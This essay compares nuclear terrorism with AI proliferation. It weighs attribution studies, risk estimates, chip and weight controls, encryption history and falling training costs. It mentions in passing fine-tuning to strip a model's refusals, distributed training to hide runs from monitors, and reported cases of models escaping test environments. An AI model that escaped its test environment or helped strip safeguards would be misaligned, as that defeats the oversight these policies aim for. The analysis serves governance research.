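One of the main arguments for invading Iraq in 2003 was that a hostile government might secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, asked whether such a government could expect to remain anonymous. A government that didn't care about retaliation could attack directly, so giving terrorists the bomb makes sense only if the victim can't trace it.

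"Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists" (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines conventional attacks because there is no data on nuclear terrorism. It uses the Global Terrorism Database to check how often investigators identified the perpetrators of more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008.

| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45% |
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
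| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

Attacks that kill more people are more often traced to the group responsible, presumably because governments try much harder to solve them. Lieber and Press argue that investigators would then have few possible sponsors to consider. Few governments sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and in 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough fissile material to make one. A government taking the risk of arming a group would also want one that it knew and trusted, which narrows the search further.

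The 97% comes from a small sample, 36 successes in 37 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Even then, a leader who gave terrorists a weapon would have only about a one-in-seven chance of escaping notice, which is poor odds when being caught would mean losing his country. Mueller gives further reasons for a government to refuse: the terrorists might choose a target the donor disapproves of, or even the donor itself, and foreign intelligence might have infiltrated them.

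A better objection is that the threat of retaliation may not be credible. Allison recounts that President Bush warned North Korea in 2006 that he would hold it fully accountable for transferring nuclear technology. North Korea turned out to have helped Syria build a reactor that could make plutonium. Bush urged Israel to take the matter to the United Nations, and in 2008, the year after Israel bombed the reactor, he took North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for steps on its own reactor. This shows that a seller could reasonably doubt a warning about sales. It doesn't refute Lieber and Press, because Syria is a state, a reactor is not a bomb, and their argument concerns the aftermath of a mass killing.

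Parts of a government might also act alone. A reader raised this with Press in a comment on *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the research, and gave Pakistan's intelligence service as an example. Press replied that no sane leader would risk his country by counting on the victim to believe that a rogue commander was responsible. This addresses the worry that a leader might fake a theft, but not the worry that a commander might really act alone. Press conceded that a bomb might reach such a commander if a regime collapsed. Leah (2013) makes a similar point about individuals in *Article Review 25*, citing Khan.

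The most important objection is that theft doesn't require a state's consent, and a government can't be deterred from something it didn't choose to do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate handover is very unlikely, but thinks the scenario was always far-fetched and that terrorists are much more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. Threatening governments over stolen material might make them guard it better, but Robert Litwak warns in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that too much emphasis on punishment can make a state less willing to cooperate in securing its material.

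### Two estimates of the risk

Bunn and Mueller both tried to quantify the danger of nuclear terrorism. Bunn supposes that two groups are capable of it and that each has a 0.3 chance per year of trying to get a weapon or material, which makes 0.6 serious attempts a year. He then divides these attempts among four routes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
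| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, the chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material. Bunn gives the group a 0.4 chance of turning what it has into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that one attempt ends in an explosion is then

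$$p = 0.20 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.056$$

With 0.6 attempts a year there are six in a decade, so the chance of at least one explosion in ten years is

$$1-(1-0.056)^{6} \approx 0.29$$

Mueller counts twenty obstacles facing a group that bribes insiders to smuggle out nuclear material. Among other things, the group has to pay off its accomplices without any of them betraying it, carry the material across borders, recruit a skilled team whose absence nobody notices, build the bomb, and smuggle a device weighing a ton or more into the target country. If the group has the same chance $q$ of clearing each obstacle, its chance of clearing all twenty is $q^{20}$. That is less than one in a million if $q$ is one half, which Mueller considers generous, and about one in 3.5 billion if $q$ is one third.

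The gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates depends mostly on the chance that a group clears each obstacle. In Bunn's model, an attempt through an insider has an 8.4% chance (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7) of ending in an explosion. Twenty equally difficult steps would give the same chance if the group cleared each one 88% of the time. So Bunn's figure implies that a serious group would usually get past each obstacle, while Mueller assumes it would fail half the time.

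Mueller's result is much too low because he multiplies as if every group were equally able. A group competent enough to clear the first ten obstacles is probably better than average at the next ten. Suppose one group in ten clears each obstacle 90% of the time and the other nine clear it about 46% of the time. The average is still one half, but the chance that a group picked at random clears all twenty is about 1.2%, more than ten thousand times Mueller's figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the more capable tenth of groups.

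Most of Bunn's inputs are guesses, as he admits, and some look high. He counts only three to six known attempts in fifteen years, which he says would imply a 0.1 to 0.2 yearly chance of an attempt per group if nobody missed any. With those figures, the ten-year risk in his formula falls to between 11% and 21%. He also gives insider theft a 30% chance of success, although he knew of no confirmed theft that terrorists had instigated. None of the known attempts produced bomb material, but that proves little because if each had a 20% chance, as he assumes, all of them would fail between a quarter and half of the time.

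The true risk is probably well below 29% and far above one in a million. Bunn's model is still the more useful of the two because it shows how much a control would reduce the risk. He calculates that halving the success rate of thefts, which would also make black-market purchases harder and deter groups from trying, would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%.

### Controls, few attempts, or luck

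In 2004 Allison predicted that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within ten years, and he bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014. He lost the bet, but in 2018 he stood by his estimate, arguing that one toss of a slightly weighted coin reveals very little about the coin. He then predicted an attack by the end of 2024 with the same 51% odds, and none occurred.

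He is right that one decade without an attack proves little, but two decades are stronger evidence. Suppose someone initially thought the true risk was equally likely to be 51% per decade or practically zero. After two decades without an attack, they should give the 51% figure a probability of about 19%. If they had started with Bunn's 29% instead, they should now give it about one in three. Allison could defend his first prediction by saying that he made it assuming governments would do little more, and that they then did a great deal. He can't defend the second this way, because he had already taken those efforts into account when he made it.

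It is harder to say how much credit the efforts deserve. The best evidence that few groups tried is that Bunn found no confirmed attack by outside terrorists that clearly aimed to steal nuclear weapons or material, even though some sites had almost no protection. Security measures can't have stopped thefts that nobody attempted, but fear of failure may have kept groups from trying. Bunn suggests that terrorists may not know which sites hold the right material, expect a huge manhunt after an open raid, or feel ready to build a bomb. A memo on an al-Qaeda laptop from 2004 advised members to use the weapons available to them and not despair over those out of reach. If scarce material put the bomb out of reach, the controls on that material worked even at sites nobody attacked.

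Harmouch credits American pressure on al-Qaeda after 2001, and quotes a former acting CIA director who agrees. That pressure surely mattered, though a former intelligence chief is not a neutral judge of it. Allison points out that terrorists also failed to mount any other attack on that scale in the United States, even with weapons that are far easier to get. He thinks their main weakness is organisation, which nuclear safeguards can't explain.

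The scarcity of fissile material is probably the main reason no non-state group has obtained a nuclear weapon. A group that wants the material needs a long project, during which it may make mistakes or be exposed by police or informers. Al-Qaeda had money, sympathisers with technical training and, for some years, a country to work in, but it still didn't obtain the material. Luck also played some part, especially in the 1990s, when dozens of countries held fissile material and guarded some of it badly. Ukraine's last highly enriched uranium was removed two years before fighting began there, but the people who arranged the removal didn't know a war was coming.

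## What the nuclear comparison gets right and wrong about AI

Scarce fissile material is probably the main reason no terrorist group has a nuclear bomb, so people who want a similar policy for AI need something equally scarce to control, and several of them choose advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and describes several plans to control the chip supply much as governments control fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium.

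### Chips, weights and uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares a chip processing data to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Data goes in and a trained model comes out, above or below some level of capability, as uranium may come out at reactor grade or bomb grade. On this account, the counterpart of bomb-grade uranium is the model itself, in practice its file of weights, rather than the chip.

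Hendrycks and colleagues compare compute to the uranium in a bomb, because more fissile material gives a bigger explosion and more compute gives a more capable model. The comparison is fair for training, but a bomb has to contain its uranium, while a model can be used on a different continent from the chips that trained it. If a group already has the weights, cutting off its supply of chips only limits how much it can run the model.

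| Property | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes | Yes, the best ones | Only while the holder keeps them secret |
| Is it used up? | Yes, each bomb needs its own | No, the same chips can train many models | No |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Can inspectors detect it? | Yes, by its radiation | Not singly, but very large clusters are visible | Hardly |
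| Does civilian use need it? | Rarely at bomb grade | Yes | Yes |

Scarcity makes chips a good target for controls. Sastry and colleagues report that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company. An advanced chip is also much harder to make than Kemp's basic centrifuge, so chip controls could hold back a rival state for longer than centrifuge controls did.

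The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI model weights is that weights can be copied. Suppose twenty organisations hold some dangerous item, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of losing it to thieves. The chance of at least one theft in a year is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. If the item is enough uranium for one bomb, the theft arms at most one group, and the police may recover the material. If it is a file of weights, the owner still has the file and may not notice the theft, and that single leak can supply everyone who wants a copy.

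Nuclear history has no close parallel to publishing a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues point out that access to weapons design information has often not been enough to produce a nuclear weapon. Published weights, by contrast, would let someone with moderate machine learning expertise use a model without having to train it.

The comparison is more mixed on detection. Inspectors rely heavily on the radiation that uranium and plutonium give off, and chips give off none, so they are harder to catch at a port. But a government would probably find a frontier training site more easily than a small enrichment plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) shows a 960-megawatt data centre campus next to the nuclear power station that supplies it, and describes both as detectable. Kemp's centrifuge plant, by contrast, would run on one diesel generator.

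Moderate-sized clusters fall in between. Some researchers want cloud providers to monitor their customers as banks do, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an organisation running chips on its own premises has no such intermediary.

The line between civilian and military use is also much clearer for nuclear technology than for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States has built agreements with nearly 50 countries around that fact. They see no equivalent line in AI, since a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

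Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology make the line between civilian and military nuclear uses sound sharper than it is. Some research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, and commercial enrichment plants could switch to making it. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while measuring a model's weights would not reveal what its user intends.

### The case against a nuclear framework

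In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) give three reasons to reject the comparison: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input that a government can reliably withhold, and its strategic value rises gradually instead of arriving all at once. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

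They contrast AI's many uses with nuclear power, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and say that AI is not itself a weapon. They accept that a model might help someone build one, but say AI is just one of several things that can make this easier for a country. Having more physics PhDs is another, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison with PhDs is weak when applied to terrorists, because a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas anyone with the weights can copy the model and train away its refusals.

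Horowitz and Kahn's argument about inputs is stronger. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Chips are the nearest candidate in AI, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. But they think this concentration is temporary. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China, expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips.

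That standard is too strict, because the nuclear cartel doesn't meet it either. Pakistan and North Korea got centrifuges despite the export rules. The cartel slowed the spread of nuclear technology, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can also slow the spread of AI. They dispute that controls could stop a technology from spreading entirely, and the nuclear record supports them on that point, at least for states.

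Their third reason is that a country gains enormously from its first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, while AI becomes more useful as it improves. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception. This difference matters a great deal in competition between states, where a year's lead may be valuable, but much less for terrorism, because a group needs only a model good enough for its attack.

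Horowitz and Kahn also argue that if open models that trail the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military functions, there would be no small set of companies or machines to control. They would focus on standards instead, modelled on those of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Standards can make hospitals and airlines use AI more safely, but they do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm and has no licence to revoke.

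Klyman and Piliero reach a similar conclusion but accept more of the comparison. They agree that nuclear weapons and large AI models both need finite physical inputs, and that governments can limit who has enough compute to build the most advanced models. But they think preventing a model's spread is next to impossible once a developer has released it.

Their solution is to restrain behaviour instead of possession. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could remove the other's ability to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. These precedents are useful for governments that have reputations, territory and trade to protect. A norm will not restrain a terrorist organisation that has decided to commit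 mass murder, so this approach leaves the question of non-state actors mostly unanswered.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) says that the United States and China made a "category error" in their July 2025 policy statements by treating AI as weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a contest over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a reasonable objection to an arms-control treaty that limits the number of models, but it doesn't apply to controls on chips, which are one of those inputs.

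### If the comparison covers only training

A defender can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the comparison only has to hold for training. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, so governments can borrow the nuclear practice of controlling inputs without treating AI as a bomb. Sastry and colleagues and the researcher Mauricio Baker take roughly this position. According to Hatz, Baker thinks inspectors could make an AI agreement no harder to verify than the nuclear arms agreements they have already handled, if they focus on things like chips and prepare the methods early.

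Hatz goes further and argues that the comparison can help even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She is right that this helps researchers, but a government choosing a policy still has to know which parts of nuclear policy will work for AI.

The reply holds for an actor that has to train its own model. It fails for anyone who can get the finished weights, and controls on training also weaken as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. Sastry and colleagues accept both limits. They want protections in place before dangerous weights become widely available, and suggest that controls on compute may delay the spread of a capability without preventing it.

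Secrecy about the finished product has a poor record against determined states. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after its spies delivered the designs, whereas a state that stole the weights of a finished model would have no comparable work left to do.

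### Encryption as a closer precedent

Encryption software, like model weights, is a file that people can copy. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes how governments held a monopoly on cryptography in the mid-twentieth century. Strong encryption needed special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars, and few people outside government had the equipment or expertise.

According to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, a handful of academic mathematicians and engineers took up cryptography in earnest in the 1970s, just as businesses saw the commercial potential of networked computers. Late in the decade, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method called RSA. The user multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires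 the two primes, and nobody has found a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them if they are large enough. This let two people who had never met communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key.

The US National Security Agency, and later the FBI, tried to gain authority over the spread of cryptography research. Their fight with academics, companies and civil-liberties groups lasted through the 1980s and 1990s. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, recalled in a talk that the US government still classed encryption systems as munitions in the 1990s and put strict export controls on them (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s*, 2024).

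For years after RSA was published, ordinary people's computers were too slow to run it. By the early 1990s personal computers were fast enough, and programs such as PGP let their owners encrypt email. The government still focused its controls on international borders, but people could send a program abroad over a telephone line, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* judges that the controls were increasingly ineffective. By around 2000 the Clinton administration had relaxed the export rules and stopped trying to control encryption within the United States.

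The monopoly on encryption broke once the method was public and the hardware to run it was cheap. Published weights meet the first condition, and falling inference costs bring the second closer for any fixed level of capability. Encryption is therefore a good guide to what happens to a model after someone publishes it. Losing control of encryption did limited damage because encryption mainly protects people, but a model that mainly helped attackers could do much more harm if it spread the same way.

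The comparison with encryption is a poor guide to how a model first gets out, because AI has an initial barrier that encryption never had. A few mathematicians could reinvent encryption with very little money, but anyone who wants the weights of a frontier model has to pay for a training run or take the weights from someone who has paid for one.

Controls on computing hardware did better than controls on encryption. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked "for all intents and purposes", although smugglers got mainframes through and the United States was the only one of 17 members to control re-exports. *H200*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns against expecting the same today, because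 thirty years of global diffusion have left the United States much less able to block important dual-use technologies. Both could be right. Smuggled chips can leak out slowly over years, whereas everyone can get a file as soon as it is published.

### What kept groups from the bomb, and whether AI shares it

Determined states got nuclear weapons and terrorist groups did not, partly because making fissile material takes years at a protected site, which a hunted organisation doesn't have. Training a frontier model presents a similar obstacle today, since it needs a large, expensive and conspicuous cluster. The obstacle is smaller for a group that only wants to match last year's models, because the cost of doing so keeps falling.

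States got past the barrier to nuclear weapons because ordinary industry could make centrifuges, or because they could buy them through Khan. Advanced chips are not yet as easy to make or buy. AI may therefore be easier to keep from states than nuclear weapons were, though Horowitz and Kahn expect that advantage to fade.

Terrorists also gained little from knowing how a bomb works if they had no uranium. No similar material is needed to complete an AI model, because the weights are the finished product. There may still be a barrier between having a model and causing mass harm. A group that wants to spread a disease needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as advice, and a brilliant model would not give a would-be nuclear terrorist any uranium. The barrier is lower for cyberattacks, which may require only software and computers.

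Fissile material cannot be copied, so a thief gets only what he carries away, and a government that gives some to a group has less left. But a state, a company or a thief can give copies of an AI model to a thousand groups and still have the model.

Governments built and kept nuclear weapons and had no customers to please, whereas private companies and commercial uses overwhelmingly drive AI research, according to a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026). Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. AI companies need customers, and some choose to publish their models' weights. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a general capability that others can improve.

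Fear of retaliation gives a nuclear state a strong reason not to arm terrorists. It is unclear whether the same fear would deter a state from giving terrorists an AI model, because the model might pass through many hands before an attack, and investigators might struggle to trace it to the state that first supplied it.

Finally, the superpowers came to agree that other countries should not have the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The world had also seen the bombing of Hiroshima, and there has been no comparable event with AI. A Foreign Affairs essay summarised in Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* argues that recent cases of models escaping their test environments are too remote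 from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure. Governments may come to share a fear of terrorists using AI even without a disaster, but a treaty signed after dangerous model weights are public could not recover them.

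## Training capacity as the line between states and non-state actors

In 2026 only states and the largest companies can train a frontier model, so any other actor that wants a powerful model has to use one that someone else trained. How long that stays true depends on how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls.

### The gap between training a model and running it

According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, but the trained model can run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

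Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development. His plan depends on the gap between the computing power needed to train a dangerous model and the much smaller amount needed to run one. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, they would have to watch even very small clusters. He concludes that preventing the training of such a model would cost far less than containing it once it exists.

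The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, its 2025 frontier model. An H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 chip. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the training run would have cost about $490 million. To finish in 100 days, xAI would have needed about 100,000 chips running around the clock, which matches Barnett's upper figure. The estimate relies partly on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different.

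Running a model is far cheaper than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold one copy of a model with a terabyte of weights, and renting them would cost about $26 an hour. An attacker who wanted to run a thousand separate copies at once would need about 13,000 chips, so large-scale use can be expensive too.

Reaching the frontier costs more than $490 million, because developers spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went into the final runs of the models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Among Chinese companies, Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over twelve months and put about 12% into final runs, while MiniMax spent $141 million and put in about 23%. Research staff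 add to the expense, and accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of frontier models in an earlier Epoch AI study.

### What each actor could spend

Good public figures for what attackers could spend on AI are scarce. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers who assess the risks of a model often leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or ungrounded. Zhang wants them to state six attributes of the attacker in advance, including financial capacity.

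The nuclear record gives a rough sense of the scale of terrorist budgets. Al-Qaeda supposedly paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, though the purchase is disputed, and the weapons budget on its computer was a few thousand dollars. Grok 4's final training run cost more than 300 times the larger sum.

Smaller states are much closer to the line. Kemp's basic centrifuge plant might have cost as little as $20 million, so a single frontier training run costs as much as two dozen such plants. But a government doesn't have to match the frontier. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent less than $220 million on a year of research compute, and many governments could find that much for a national model if they could also get the chips and the engineers. (Chip export controls aim at exactly that condition.)

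### How the line moves

Suppose a model with some fixed capability costs $C$ to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of $g$ every year. After $t$ years it costs $C/g^t$. An actor with a budget of $B$ can afford it once $C/g^t = B$, which happens after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

years. Take a capability that costs $500 million today, close to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, and a group with $1 million. The cost has to fall 500-fold. If it falls threefold a year, the group waits about 5.7 years. At sixfold it waits 3.5 years, and at sixtyfold 1.5 years.

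The table repeats the sum for other actors. The budgets are round-number assumptions, not estimates of what any real group has.

| Actor and assumed budget | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 6 | Years at g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor, $10,000 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Terrorist organisation, $1 million | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Criminal group, $20 million | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Smaller state, $100 million | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

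These waits are somewhat too short because they don't account for spending on experiments or failed runs. At $g = 3$, a group's wait would be 1.4 years longer if it had to spend as large a share of its budget on experiments as MiniMax did, and 2.1 years longer with OpenAI's share.

Most of the uncertainty about when the terrorist organisation gets the model comes from the rate $g$ rather than the budget. If the organisation has $10 million instead of $1 million, it gets the model 2.1 years sooner at $g = 3$ and about seven months sooner at $g = 60$. The choice between $g = 3$ and $g = 60$ changes the date by more than four years.

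### Why published rates run from 3 to 60

The factor $g$ combines two trends. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the first trend at about 1.3-fold a year and the second at about threefold, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Multiplying the two rates gives a $g$ of about 3.9, so the group with $1 million would wait 4.6 years.

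Past cases support a similar rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a group at MIT, all between about threefold and fourfold a year.

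The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper also gives a median of 16 from the same data, and forecasts a rate of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. If the rate is in that range, the group with $1 million would wait between fourteen months and nine years.

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between needing less compute for the same capability and getting more capability from the same compute. MIRI estimates the first, which it calls catch-up progress, and this is the relevant measure for when a small group could copy an old model. Catching up is easier than discovery. Denain and Wu describe how a lagging company can skip experiments because it already knows what worked, or can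 train on text that a stronger model produced.

Catch-up estimates also depend on benchmark scores, and a developer can tune a cheap model to do well on a test without making it equally good at other tasks. A reader replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score was a reasonable estimate, but that it still overstated real progress.

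Short gaps between models can greatly inflate the estimated rate at which compute requirements fall. If a developer matches a rival's model one month later with a fifth of the compute, treating that as a monthly trend implies a yearly reduction by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns against this figure.

Researchers are not sure what causes the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that most of it may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If the best data comes from stronger models or private collections, a group working alone would not get the full benefit.

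The usual figure of 3 may also be too high for small actors. Suppose a new method saves nothing on a small run and nine-tenths of the compute on a huge one. A comparison of huge runs from different years will show a tenfold improvement, but a group with $1 million will not get it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper which argues that most measured progress came from a handful of methods like this. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a simple model of the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so capabilities stall if compute stops growing.

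In that extreme case, a small group would gain only from cheaper chips. If chips became 1.3 times cheaper each year, the group would wait about 24 years to afford the $500 million model.

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence against the extreme case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it in 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Grok 4 is newer and took about 88 times as many chip-hours, so the comparison is not like-for-like, but it shows that much of the progress from huge runs carries over to runs costing a few million dollars. It doesn't show that the progress carries over to runs costing $10,000, so the lone actor's row in the table is the least reliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also says that people limited to small budgets might develop methods suited to small runs,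 as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

A rate of 3 or 4 therefore has decent support for a competent developer working from published knowledge. Rates of 16 or 60 probably describe developers who borrow a lot from stronger models and so no longer rely on their own training.

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research, because each published improvement lowers the compute needed for a dangerous model. He proposes tracking the fairly few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them about their work, though he expects trouble if they move to uncooperative countries or if AI systems start doing the research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method. Companies already slow the spread of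 methods a little for commercial reasons. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Someone who starts from existing weights doesn't have to repeat the original training run. A budget of $1 million buys about 500,000 H100-hours, or some 200 chips for 100 days. That is 0.2% of the compute used to train Grok 4, which is far too little to train a rival but a lot for adapting a finished model. Zhang notes that an attacker can use fine-tuning to add harmful capabilities as well as to remove a model's refusals.

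Fine-tuning works best when the base model already has most of the relevant knowledge or the attacker has good examples to train on. A terrorist group with a weak base model and no expert data would probably get a model that is more obedient but still weak. What a group can do with its money therefore depends mainly on the best weights it can steal or download, and hardly at all on its capacity to train.

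### Spreading a run over many small sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates constantly, so developers put them close together and link them with fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then merge the copies, which needs much less communication. Someone could in principle use these methods to train a large model on many clusters, each too small for an inspector to notice.

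Barnett proposes that governments ban training above a set amount of compute and gather all large clusters into monitored data centres. He considers distributed training one of the main threats to this plan and suggests several responses: limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, asking internet providers to look for the traffic from such training, or using intelligence agencies to find the sites. Each has drawbacks. A lower size limit would mean tracking many more owners, and a competent team might disguise its traffic. Both frontier companies and smaller groups also keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

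But distributed training only hides a large run and doesn't make it cheap. A criminal group that secretly controlled 1,000 H100s in hacked data centres would need 28 years to supply the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4, even if slow connections caused no delays. Distributed training most helps actors who can already pay for the chips, such as a state cheating on an agreement or a company avoiding a domestic limit. It helps non-state groups only after the cost of the capability has fallen close to what they can afford, and by then they might be able to use one ordinary cluster.

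### Small specialised models

Using training capacity as the line assumes that dangerous models need a lot of compute, and some may not. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold took about $10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. An H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed would do that much work in about 112 hours, at a rental cost of around $225.

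Pilz and colleagues think that specialised AlphaFold-like models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts could significantly help someone develop biological weapons. A lone actor could afford to train such a model today. Any training threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would miss it, and so would a rule about large clusters.

Data and expertise have always been bigger obstacles to building such a model than compute. AlphaFold's developers were leading specialists, and they trained it on protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Anyone building a model to make viruses more dangerous would need data on which changes have that effect, and there is much less of this than there is data on protein structures. They would also need the expertise to judge the model's suggestions and the laboratory skill to test them. Few terrorist groups have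 these skills, but a state weapons programme might, so cheap specialised models could help state programmes more than terrorists. The risk from terrorists would grow if a general model could supply the missing expertise, or if a legitimate laboratory published a dangerous specialised model in ready-to-use form.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help everyone, including the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each actor reach a higher level for the same spending. In their example, nobody can reach capability X at first. A large developer reaches it after one round of improvements, a medium-sized company after a second, and an individual after a third. By then, the large developer has moved well beyond X.

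That version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, an assumption that favours the followers, but the leaders' spending has risen sharply. Pilz and colleagues put GPT-3's training cost at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The leaders also keep some of their algorithms secret and design some of their own chips.

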